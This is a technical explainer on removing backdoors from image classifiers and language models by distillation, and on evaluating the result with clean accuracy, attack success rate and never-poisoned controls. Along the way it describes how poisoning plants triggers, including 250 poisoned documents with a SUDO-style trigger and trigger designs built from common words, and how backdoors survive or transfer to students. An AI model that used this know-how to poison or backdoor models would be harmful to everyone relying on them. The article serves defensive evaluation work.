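# Erasing a backdoor by distilling into a fresh student: what clean accuracy and attack success rate can and cannot show

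## Backdoors, distillation, and what "erased" can mean

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a certain feature, the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. A trigger may be a patch of pixels in a photograph, a string of characters in a prompt, or something subtler, such as a slight warping of the whole image. In a classifier, the attacker usually picks one label, the target class, that triggered inputs should receive. A language model has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker instead picks a target behaviour, such as refusing the request or answering in another language.

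Backdoors matter to anyone who uses a model somebody else trained, or who trains a model on material from the open web. One defence is to train a new model on the suspect model's outputs and discard the original. If the new model is still accurate and the known trigger no longer works on it, people tend to say the defence has erased the backdoor, but "erased" can mean much more than those two results support.

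### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the target. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data made up of these examples.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the classic image example in *BadNets*, using a dataset of US traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs, labelled those pictures "speed limit", and trained a sign detector on a mixture of these and ordinary pictures. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for one trained without the poisoned pictures. It labelled stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign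 with 95% confidence. A buyer who tested this detector only on clean photographs would find it 0.7 points less accurate than the unpoisoned one and have no reason to worry.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document consisted of normal text, a trigger string, and then random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the work, shows one that opens with a sentence about phosphate uptake in plant cells, continues with the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and ends in multilingual nonsense. The attack was meant to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to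 produce this behaviour, while 100 were not.

Those 250 documents amount to 0.0035% of the training tokens of the smallest model and 0.00016% of the largest. The attack works about equally well on both, although the rates differ more than twentyfold, so a poisoning rate without a document count is a poor measure of how strongly a language model has been poisoned.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher, on a set of inputs called the transfer set. In the defence discussed here, the teacher is the suspect model or a partly repaired copy of it.

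The standard form comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, z for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, making the small ones large enough to learn from. The resulting probabilities form a soft label, unlike a hard label, which specifies only one class.

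Suppose a teacher sorts signs into three classes and receives a photograph of a stop sign. The scores below are invented, and the student is partway through training.

| | Stop | Speed limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's scores | 3 | 0 | 0 |
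| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 3 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, mixes a matching term with a label term:

loss = α · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student) + (1 − α) · (−ln of the student's probability for the true label)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. Both sets of probabilities in this term use the raised temperature, while the label term uses T = 1. The factor T² compensates for the matching term's gradient, which shrinks roughly as 1/T² when the temperature rises. The weight α sets how much each term contributes to the loss.

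In the example, the divergence at T = 3 is about 0.054, and multiplying by 9 gives 0.48. The label term is −ln 0.909, about 0.095. With α at one half, the loss is 0.29, mostly from matching, even though the student already gives the right answer 91% probability. The student still lacks the teacher's ranking of the two wrong answers, in which this sign looks more like a speed-limit sign than a warning sign. Further training will lower the student's score for "warning" until the ranking agrees.

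Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the label term. Some defenders drop the label term, which lets them use unlabelled images. With language models, the same loss applies at each token, and the "classes" are all the tokens that could come next. In a cruder version, the student trains on text generated by the teacher, without the teacher's probabilities.

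### Why a fresh student should be clean

A fresh student is one that starts from weights not taken from the suspect model. There are two reasons to expect it to be free of the backdoor. First, the defender deletes the suspect's weights, along with whatever the attacker wrote into them. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a completely untrained student, which has the least risk of inheriting anything malicious but suffers a substantial drop in accuracy. Second, clean inputs do not trigger the backdoor. The defence in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) relies on this, though its student keeps part of the suspect's weights. If the teacher never misbehaves on the transfer set, the student has no misbehaviour to copy.

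This is a good argument, but it hides two assumptions.

One assumption is that the transfer set contains no triggers. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited or Learned?* They trained language models with a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal whenever a rare two-letter string appeared, then distilled each model into a smaller one on 3,000 prompts. With no triggered prompts in the transfer set, the students refused on the trigger no more often than on other two-letter strings. With 150 triggered prompts, all with the string at the end, the students refused on 95% to 97% of triggered test prompts. So for this kind of trigger, whether distillation removes the backdoor depends almost entirely on the assumption, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot search the transfer set for it. A defender who draws the transfer set from the same source as the suspect's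 training data may well collect some of the attacker's examples too.

A backdoor can also survive distillation when nobody has tampered with the transfer set. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) distinguishes artificial patterns, which are absent from clean data and so are lost in distillation, from patterns that occur naturally in clean data, which an attacker can choose as triggers for that reason.

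The other assumption is that the teacher's answers to clean inputs carry no trace of the backdoor. An old experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows why this can't be taken for granted. They removed every 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits and distilled a student on the rest. After they corrected the student's general bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the soft labels on other digits. A student can therefore learn something that was left out of the transfer set. The experiment is not evidence that a patch backdoor would transfer this way, because a yellow square has much less in common with a clean stop sign than a 3 has with other digits, which share its strokes.

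Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond Owls*. Their teachers answered in French on an average of 95.5% of prompts containing a female name. Students trained to match a teacher's probabilities on number sequences that contained no names or French then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names (15.0% to 38.8% across the three students) and on none of the others. However, these students started from the same base model as the teacher, and shared ancestry seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers tried to pass a different trait, skill at counting letters, to a model from another family, it did not transfer. A student that starts from random weights is therefore much safer than one that starts from the same public model as the attacker, although both count as fresh.

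A backdoor can also transfer without shared ancestry. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, distilled backdoored language models on ordinary instructions with no backdoor examples. Students that trained on the teacher's text refused on at most 3% of triggered prompts, while students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused on 19% to 85.5%. One of the probability-matching students, which refused on 56.5%, was smaller than its teacher and so could not have started from the same weights. The trigger combined words that are common in the transfer set. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes this design: the words often appear individually but rarely together, so a transfer set can contain them without containing the whole trigger. This probably explains the difference from Sumit and colleagues' experiments, where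 students also matched probabilities but did not acquire a backdoor triggered by a rare string absent from their training data.

Both assumptions look reasonable when the trigger is a plain patch on an image and the student starts from random weights, but an evaluation still has to test whether they hold.

### The four claims

Most such evaluations rely on two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker's target.

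A defender who reports high clean accuracy, a low attack success rate and an "erased" backdoor could be making any of four claims, and each asks for more evidence than the one before:

1. The original trigger no longer works.
2. No close variant of the trigger works.
3. The backdoor is no easier to reinstall than it would be in a never-poisoned model.
4. No unknown backdoor remains.

A low attack success rate is direct evidence for claim 1. But "no longer works" cannot mean a rate of zero, because even a model that was never poisoned will misclassify some triggered inputs as the target class.

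Claim 2 does not follow from claim 1. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for small changes to the original trigger that would fool image classifiers that had already gone through a defence. For one defence, the average attack success rate was 2.4% with the original trigger and 96.5% with the altered one. But this kind of search also fools clean models. Averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, it succeeded 79.3% of the time on defended models and 61.7% on clean ones. Taken literally, then, claim 2 is false of nearly every image classifier, poisoned or not. The useful version of the claim is that close variants of the trigger work no better than they would on a model that never had a backdoor.

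Claim 3 concerns what remains in the weights, whether or not any input can currently activate it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained defended classifiers on 1,000 images, only a few of them triggered. After five passes the backdoor returned, with average attack success rates of roughly 82% and 85% for two of the strongest defences, while the rates for clean models given the same retraining stayed low. One treatment, fine-tuning the suspect model on real triggered images with their correct labels, did withstand the retraining. Claim 3 is therefore not impossible to meet, but this treatment requires the defender to know the exact trigger.

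All the image defences in these two studies repair the suspect model and keep all or most of its weights. A fresh student keeps none of them, so claims 2 and 3 are more plausible for it from the start. This doesn't establish either claim, because a student can still learn a backdoor through its transfer set or the teacher's probabilities. A low attack success rate with the original trigger doesn't establish them either, since the models that failed these tests also had low rates.

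Claim 4 differs from the first three, because the evidence for those starts from a trigger that the evaluator already has. An attacker could have planted a second backdoor with a different trigger. A student might pass every test for the yellow square and still respond to a flower sticker, which Gu and colleagues also used as a trigger. Their detector with the flower backdoor scored 90.2% on clean signs, slightly above the 90.0% scored by the detector without a backdoor, but it output "speed limit" for 93.7% of stop signs with the flower on them. Clean accuracy did not reveal this backdoor, and an attack success rate measured with the yellow square would not reveal it either.

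## Setting up the distillation: how much of the suspect model the student keeps

A student can become accurate by starting with some of the suspect model's weights, learning to match its internal activations, or learning from a large transfer set. Any of these can also transfer the backdoor. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the defender set up the distillation to interpret an attack success rate, and this setup differs a great deal even among defences with the same name.

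The simplest set-up comes from Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*. The defender runs clean, unlabelled images through the backdoored classifier (the teacher) and trains a new model to give the same answers. The defender does not repair the teacher, but Yoshida and Fujino reported that the distilled model performed as well as a clean one.

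*Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020) also uses the suspect model to find poisoned training data. The defender runs the suspect and the student on the original training data and looks for images that they classify differently, since the attacker probably tampered with those. The student must be accurate, because its ordinary mistakes also show up as disagreements. Another paper by the same researchers from that year, *Disabling Backdoor and Identifying Poison Data by Using Knowledge Distillation*, has both steps in its title.

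Later defences mostly assume that the defender has only a few thousand clean images, or none. A model trained from scratch learns poorly from so few, so several of these defences initialise the student with weights from the suspect model.

### Starting from the suspect's weights

People often cite Neural Attention Distillation as the distillation defence. But its student is the poisoned network itself. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, proceed as follows:

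1. Copy the suspect and fine-tune the copy on a small set of clean, labelled images. This copy becomes the teacher.
2. Freeze the teacher, and take the original suspect, backdoor included, as the student.
3. Train the student on the same images to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds strongly. A layer of an image classifier has many channels, each of which is a grid of activations. To get the map A, Li and colleagues squared every activation and added up the channels, which leaves one number per grid position. The loss is:

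loss = cross-entropy with the true labels + β · Σ ‖ A_T / ‖A_T‖ − A_S / ‖A_S‖ ‖

The sum runs over three depths in the network, A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps, and β weights the matching term. Suppose a layer has a 2 × 2 grid, and the student's squared activations add up to 9 in the top left corner, 5 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, while the teacher's add up to 9, 1 and 0 in the same places. Dividing each map by its length gives 0.87 and 0.49 for the student, and 0.99 and 0.11 for the teacher. The distance between the maps is 0.39, and training will reduce it mainly by weakening the student's response in the bottom right.

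They tested this mostly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, and gave the defender 5% of the clean training data. Averaged over six attacks, the attack success rate fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 37.36%, so the attention matching contributed to the drop. When the defender had only 1% of the clean training data, the attack success rate after the defence was 35.93%.

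Li and colleagues used a different β for each attack, which a real defender can't do without knowing the attack. They suggest that such a defender could instead raise β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level. They also found that training for too long makes the student overfit to its only partly repaired teacher, so they recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images levels off.

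In one side experiment, they replaced the fine-tuned teacher with a network they had trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data. This teacher's clean accuracy was only 61.2%, but the student, which still started with the suspect's weights, reached 74.5%. Both learned from the same images and labels, so the student's extra 13 points probably came from those starting weights.

A fresh student starts without the suspect model's weights, so the 7.22%, which comes from repairing a poisoned network, doesn't show how well distilling into a fresh student works. With the same data, I expect a fresh student to have less of the backdoor but also to be much less accurate. Neural Attention Distillation doesn't test either prediction.

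The attack success rate has also varied widely in other groups' tests. Pang and colleagues, using 2,500 labelled images, reported average rates of 11.26% on CIFAR-10 and 31.83% on a set of German traffic signs. On the traffic signs, one attack that overlays a faint wave pattern still succeeded 96.64% of the time, although they had made the pattern three times as strong as on CIFAR-10. In *MEDIC*, Xu, Tao and colleagues trained their backdoored models with data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which made the backdoors harder to remove. Neural Attention Distillation then left a success rate of 95.9% for an attack that poisons images without changing their labels, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 9.18% for an attack of the same kind.

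A student that inherits the suspect model's weights can keep a weakened backdoor even when its attack success rate is low. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, applied Neural Attention Distillation to three models with patch triggers and got an average attack success rate of 3.6%. The rate rose to 40% when they pasted four copies of the same patch into each image, and to 62% with nine copies.

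### Keeping only some of the weights

Pang and colleagues use the unmodified suspect model as the teacher. The student starts as a copy of it, with a random selection of its weights replaced by new random values. They replace 1% of the weights in the earliest layers, rising to 27% in the last large blocks, and 10% in the final classifying layer. This comes to about 20% of the network, because the later layers hold most of the weights. They then train the student to match the suspect's output probabilities, with no label term in the loss.

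On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 unlabelled images, the average attack success rate over six attacks fell from 97.18% to 3.74%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. On the traffic signs, the attack success rate fell from 97.48% to 0.54% and clean accuracy from 97.91% to 97.05%.

They replaced more of the later layers because early layers detect simple features that every class needs. When they reversed the pattern and randomised mostly early layers, still about 20% of the weights in total, the attack success rate was slightly lower, at 2.11%, but accuracy dropped to 86.30% because the student had too few images to relearn what it had lost. Accuracy would presumably drop much further if the student kept none of the weights, which helps explain why so few of these defences use a completely fresh student.

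About 80% of this student's weights still come from the attacker's model. Its results are better evidence about fresh students than those of Neural Attention Distillation, because it learns from the raw suspect model's outputs, as a fresh student would. But if the partly copied student has a backdoor, the evaluator cannot tell whether it came from the teacher's outputs or from the copied weights.

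### Starting from random weights and copying the inside

In 2023 Xu and colleagues took the head start away. Their student, which they call a clone, has the same architecture as the suspect but starts from random weights. To make up for the loss, they have it match the suspect's internal activations as well as the correct labels. The identical architecture makes this possible, because every neuron in the clone has a counterpart in the suspect. For an input x, the matching loss is:

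Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · ( (suspect's activation of neuron i − clone's activation of neuron i) / σᵢ )²

Here σᵢ is the usual spread of that neuron's activation, which keeps neurons with large values from dominating. The weight wᵢ(x) is high only if the neuron responds unusually strongly to this image and has a large effect on the classification. Xu and colleagues score each property separately, multiply the two scores and take the square root, so a neuron that scores near zero on either gets little weight. A neuron that serves only the backdoor should respond weakly to clean images, so training on those images should not push the clone to copy it.

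The CIFAR-10 experiments used 5% of the data, with labels. Over nine attacks on several datasets, the average attack success rate fell from about 89% to about 8%, and average clean accuracy fell from about 89% to 87%. Against the attack that Neural Attention Distillation barely affected, the clone's attack success rate was 16.8%. The adjustments a defender has to make are also realistic, since the strictness of the weighting was set to give clean accuracy comparable with that of the other defences.

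The most informative result for an evaluator is that the attack success rate fell only to 36% on average when the clone had to match all neurons equally, without the importance weights. This clone had inherited none of the suspect's weights and trained only on clean images. Xu and colleagues explain that faithful cloning tends to produce the same weights again, which in effect rebuilds the suspect, including parts that the defender wanted to leave behind.

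Li and colleagues found something similar. When they matched raw activations, the attack success rate stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% when they matched attention maps. They suggest that summing over channels mixes neurons that serve the backdoor with ordinary ones, so training on clean images alters both. Their student started from the suspect model, so the two experiments aren't equivalent, but both suggest that matching every internal activation tends to preserve a backdoor.

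Starting the student from random weights is therefore not enough to rule out inheritance. A student that matches only the suspect's outputs gets much less information about it than one that matches thousands of its neurons. Xu and colleagues present the extra information as an advantage, and for accuracy it is. They also prove, for a simple two-layer network, that their upper bound on the clone's loss is no higher than the bound for ordinary distillation when both match the suspect's outputs equally well. This result concerns clean performance and compares only upper bounds, so the clone's actual loss could still be higher than that of ordinary distillation.

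### Choosing the transfer set

More clean data usually helps, but it doesn't always weaken the backdoor. When Pang and colleagues doubled their unlabelled images to 5,000, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.59% to 92.11%, but the average attack success rate also rose, from 3.74% to 4.87%. Nearly all of that increase in attack success came from one attack, whose trigger slightly warps the whole image and whose success rate rose from 9.86% to 16.67%.

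The warping trigger's attack success rate also depended on the kind of label, falling from 9.86% to 3.16% when the student learned from the suspect's hard labels instead of its probabilities. Averaged over all six attacks, hard labels lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy by about one percentage point. This resembles the language-model experiments of Mansurov and colleagues, in which students that matched probabilities picked up far more of a backdoor than students that trained on text. Pang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence, however, because their student already had most of the suspect's weights. An evaluator who has the compute for a second run should try both kinds of label.

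Images from the wrong source are riskier. Pang and colleagues also tried to clean their CIFAR-10 models with pictures that didn't come from CIFAR-10:

| Transfer set | Average attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | 3.74% | 91.59% | 9.86% (warping) |
| 2,500 traffic signs | 17.99% | 82.59% | 83.89% (warping) |
| 2,500 general photographs | 15.32% | 91.06% | 61.75% (blended noise) |
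| 20,000 photographs from 1,000 classes | 9.71% | 91.99% | 22.60% (warping) |

Distilling with the general photographs preserved accuracy almost perfectly but left one backdoor working more than half the time, which a defender could not detect from clean accuracy. Adding more of these photographs made the backdoors with three of the subtler triggers work more often. Pang and colleagues suspect that some pictures from the web contain faint noise resembling those triggers. If so, the transfer set was accidentally activating the teacher's backdoors.

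Their main transfer sets used images from the datasets' original test data, which the attacker had not poisoned. A real defender may not have data known to be clean, so an evaluation meant to reflect practice should include at least one transfer set collected the way the defender would collect it. *BeDKD* (2025) describes a distillation defence that requires a small amount of poisoned data as well as clean data. A defender who has poisoned examples already knows a lot about the attack, so good results with this defence don't carry over to defenders who know nothing about it.

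Some defenders have no data at all. Yan and colleagues designed DHBE for them, and it uses two generators, which are networks that produce images. One generator looks for images on which the student and the suspect disagree, and the student then trains to agree with the suspect on them. The other looks for small patches that change the student's own output as much as possible, and the student trains to ignore those patches. For a generated image x and a generated patch p, the student minimises:

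‖ suspect(x) − student(x) ‖ + λ · ‖ student(x) − student(x + p) ‖

The distances are sums of absolute differences, and λ is 0.1. Over nine combinations of attack and patch size on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 87.31% to 1.59%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.95% to 94.27%. The attack success rate also stayed low, at 1.2%, when Yan and colleagues pasted the trigger nine times.

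These are the best numbers of any method here, but they don't come from a fresh student. The third line of the algorithm copies the suspect's weights into the student to speed up training. A reader who looks only at the overview could easily miss this, because it describes the suspect as being "distilled" into a clean model. The patch term also relies on the trigger changing the image only a little. Yan and colleagues describe the result as a solution for patch backdoors.

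Without the patch term, distillation on generated images can pass the backdoor to the student. When Yan and colleagues ran it this way, the attack success rate averaged 50% over many triggers and reached 98% for some. The generator searches for inputs on which student and teacher differ, and a backdoor that the student doesn't have yet creates such inputs. The search can therefore produce something like the trigger, although nobody put one into the data. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* examines the same danger across ten attacks, comparing ordinary distillation on clean training images with methods that use synthetic or unrelated ones. An evaluator should treat synthetic data as a separate condition, not as a substitute for clean images.

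### Repairing or combining teachers

Yoshida and Fujino train their student directly on the outputs of the unmodified suspect model. Other defenders repair the suspect model before distilling from it, which may help the student but makes the result harder to interpret.

In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wanted a student smaller than the suspect model so that it could run on cheap devices. To demonstrate the problem, they uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, downloaded it from another account and distilled it by matching internal features. The student still had the backdoor. The attack's designers had built it to survive transfer to a student, so this doesn't show that ordinary backdoors would also survive.

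RobustKD is based on the observation that, in a sample of one hundred images, internal activations varied more in three backdoored models than in normal ones. It therefore reduces this variance in the features of the suspect model, which acts as the teacher, before the student learns from them, and it uses the true labels to limit the loss of accuracy. The method reduced attack success rates by 85% on average. The student is a smaller network, so it can't be a copy of the suspect, but it still learns from the suspect's internal features, and whether it is clean depends on how well reducing the variance worked.

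A defender could also dilute the backdoor by using several suspect models. In *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) imagine a buyer who orders the same classifier from seven suppliers, all of them malicious. Each model has its own trigger, but all seven triggers lead to the same target class. The buyer averages the models' raw scores and trains an intermediate model on those averages and the true labels. A compact student then learns from the intermediate model in the same way. Both steps use a small set of clean, labeled images (4,000 for CIFAR-10).

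The final attack success rate was about 0.1% on handwritten digits and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. On the digits, much of this protection came from combining the seven backdoored models. A simple majority vote among them already had a rate of only 5.6%, and averaging their outputs gave 17.2%. A trigger that works on one model usually fails on the other six, so the combined teacher is fairly clean before distillation begins. The result supports buying models from several suppliers, provided that their triggers differ, but it is much less informative about a defender who has only one suspect model.

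An evaluation with a repaired or combined teacher should always report that teacher's attack success rate. If the teacher's rate is 5% and the student's is 3%, distillation has lowered it very little. If the teacher's rate is 99% and the student's is 3%, the drop comes from distillation itself, which is the case that the argument for fresh students is about.

### The methods by inheritance

The table lists the methods by how many of the suspect model's weights the student starts with. It leaves out attack success rates because the teams attacked different networks with different triggers, so ranking the methods by those rates would mean little.

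| Method | Suspect's weights in the student | Teacher | What the student matches | Transfer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation, Li and colleagues | All | Fine-tuned copy of the suspect | Attention maps and true labels | 5% of the training data, labelled |
| DHBE, Yan and colleagues | All | Raw suspect | Outputs, while ignoring generated patches | Generated images only |
| Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data, Pang and colleagues | About 80% | Raw suspect | Output probabilities | 2,500 unlabelled images |
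| MEDIC, Xu and colleagues | None | Raw suspect | Activations of important neurons, and true labels | 5% of CIFAR-10, labelled |
| RobustKD, Chen and colleagues | None | Suspect with repaired features | Internal features and true labels | Labelled images |
| Multi-stage distillation, Heydari and colleagues | None | Model trained on seven suspects' averaged scores | Outputs and true labels | 4,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10 |
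| Original distillation defence, Yoshida and Fujino | None | Raw suspect | Outputs | Clean, unlabelled images |

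## Measuring clean accuracy and the cost of the defence

A fresh student usually has lower clean accuracy than the suspect model. The meaning of this drop depends on which baseline an evaluator reports, though people tend to read it as the effect of removing the backdoor. The same student can be seven points less accurate than the suspect but only one point less accurate than a student distilled from a clean teacher.

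A model's clean accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point from a single training run is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Three baselines for a fresh student

Suppose a defender distils a suspect classifier into a fresh student, and an evaluator trains three more models for comparison. These accuracies are invented:

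| Model | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Suspect teacher | 92% |
| Fresh student of the suspect | 85% |
| Same student network, trained on the same clean images without a teacher | 62% |
| Never-poisoned teacher | 93% |
| Fresh student of the never-poisoned teacher | 86% |

The student's clean accuracy is usually compared with the suspect teacher's, and here it is 7 points lower. The user loses those 7 points by switching models, so this is the right number for deciding whether the student is good enough to use. It doesn't show why accuracy fell, which could be because of the poison, a small transfer set, a smaller network or too little training.

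The next baseline is a student trained without a teacher, using only clean images and their true labels. Compared with this baseline, the defender gains 23 points of accuracy by distilling from a model that may contain a backdoor. If the gain were close to zero, there would be no reason to distil, because the baseline student can't inherit anything from the teacher. The gain is probably large when clean data is scarce, since the network that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10 reached only 61.2% accuracy. If the transfer set has no labels, the evaluator has to add some to run this baseline. The baseline also needs as much tuning as the distilled student got, or the teacher will look more useful than it is.

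The clean teacher's student is also 7 points less accurate than its teacher, although there was no backdoor to remove. In this example, then, the drop comes from distilling into this network with this transfer set, regardless of the teacher. The suspect's student is one point less accurate than the clean teacher's student, but the suspect was already one point less accurate than the clean teacher before distillation.

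### The never-poisoned twin

Defence papers often leave out this last control. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, checked six influential papers and found that none had run its defence on a clean model and reported the accuracy lost. They then did this for eight defences. (This is a different Xu from the one behind MEDIC.) Tare is the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to get the weight of the contents. Here it means the accuracy that a model with no backdoor loses when the defence is applied.

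Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public toolkit and leaderboard for backdoor attacks and defences. For each poisoned CIFAR-10 model, they trained a twin with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed, and put both through the same defence. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin's 50,000 training images included ten poisoned ones, compared with 5,000 for the poisoned model. They accepted a twin only if the trigger worked on it less than 5% of the time. They also trained some twins with no poisoned images, which changed the measured loss of clean accuracy by at most 0.35 points.

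With an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image, ten poisoned images gave the twin an attack success rate of 11% to 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for a model that had never seen the trigger. The researchers had to reduce the number of poisoned images to one for that attack. An evaluator should therefore measure the twin's attack success rate before using it as a control.

Each comparison consists of four accuracies. These are for SAU, a defence that trains the model to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, against the patch trigger from *BadNets*:

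| | Before the defence | After the defence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.64% | 90.25% | 1.39 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 91.01% | 2.70 |
| Twin's lead | 2.07 | 0.76 | |

A normal evaluation includes only the top row, which shows a 1.39-point drop in clean accuracy. But the same defence lowers clean accuracy by almost twice as much in a model that has no backdoor, so the 1.39-point drop can't simply be the result of removing the backdoor.

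All eight defences cost the twin some accuracy. The figures are averages over up to eleven training runs, and a negative number is a gain:

| Defence | What it does | Cost to the poisoned model | Cost to the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Matches a fine-tuned copy's attention maps | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes channels that clean images barely activate, then fine-tunes | −0.22 | 1.05 |
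| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | Removes neurons that are sensitive to adversarial noise | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | Trains against small adversarial image changes | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | Searches for trigger-like changes and unlearns them | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | Retrains on the poisoned data and unlearns suspicious examples | 9.39 | 33.2 |

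Seven of the eight defences lower the twin's clean accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points. The eighth, ABL, ruins the twin's accuracy because it treats the training examples with the lowest loss as poisoned and unlearns them. Almost none of the twin's training data is poisoned, so ABL unlearns good data. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure of the method and leave it out of their averages.

Across the other seven, the defence lowers clean accuracy by an average of 2.34 points in the poisoned model and 1.98 in the twin, a difference of 0.36 points. After the defence, the twin is 2.42 points more accurate than the poisoned model. These figures differ because the poisoned model was already about two points behind before the defence. The 0.36 points may not be the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because nobody knows how much of that initial gap the defence would have closed in a model without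 a backdoor.

To test the correction, the researchers lowered the accuracy of clean models in two ways and applied the subtraction to them. These models had no backdoor, so the result should have been zero. For models trained on some wrong labels, which started 1.21 points behind, it was −0.65 points. For models trained on less data, which started 1.12 points behind, it was +0.25, which was within the noise. The correction therefore depends on why the model was less accurate, which is unknown for a poisoned model. Xu and colleagues print the twin's accuracy loss beside the reported loss and correct neither, which seems right. An evaluator can say with confidence that this defence lowers a clean model's accuracy by 2.70 points, but not that removing the backdoor lowers accuracy by 0.76 points.

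The twin doesn't change which defence looks cheapest against a given attack, since every defence starts from the same poisoned model. It does matter to a buyer who isn't sure that a model has a backdoor. If the chance of one is p, the expected cost of running a defence is:

(1 − p) · cost to the twin + p · cost to the poisoned model

By the usual measure, SAU loses less accuracy than Neural Attention Distillation, at 1.39 points against 2.10, but on clean models it loses far more, at 2.70 against 0.33. The expected losses are equal when p, the probability of a backdoor, is about 0.77, so a buyer who thinks a backdoor is less likely than that would lose less accuracy on average with Neural Attention Distillation. This reversal appeared with the *BadNets* trigger but not with the other attacks, so these results are not a basis for choosing a defence in general.

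### When a defence seems to improve the model

Some papers report that a defence raises clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to a few lines in BackdoorBench's configuration files.

The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each training update. Most recipes lower it towards the end so that the weights can settle, and a model trained without this reduction is usually less accurate. For three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction for epoch 100. Training stops after 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, so the rate never falls. The schedules come from the original training runs, which lasted 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without moving the reductions.

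A defence that fine-tunes such a model gives it some of the training it missed. CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard had accuracies spanning 31 points before fine-tuning and were all within 3.5 points of one another afterwards. When a defence brings nearly every model to the same level, the reported drop in accuracy depends mostly on where the model started. A model that starts below that level gains accuracy, so removing its backdoor appears to have improved it.

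The researchers proved the cause by swapping the schedules. They trained WaNet's models with the gradually falling rate that BackdoorBench uses for *BadNets*, and *BadNets* models with WaNet's constant rate, changing nothing else. Then they measured what fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation cost the never-poisoned twins, over eleven seeds per row:

| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Average cost to the twin |
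|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Constant (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falling (swapped) | 94.18% | +0.78 |
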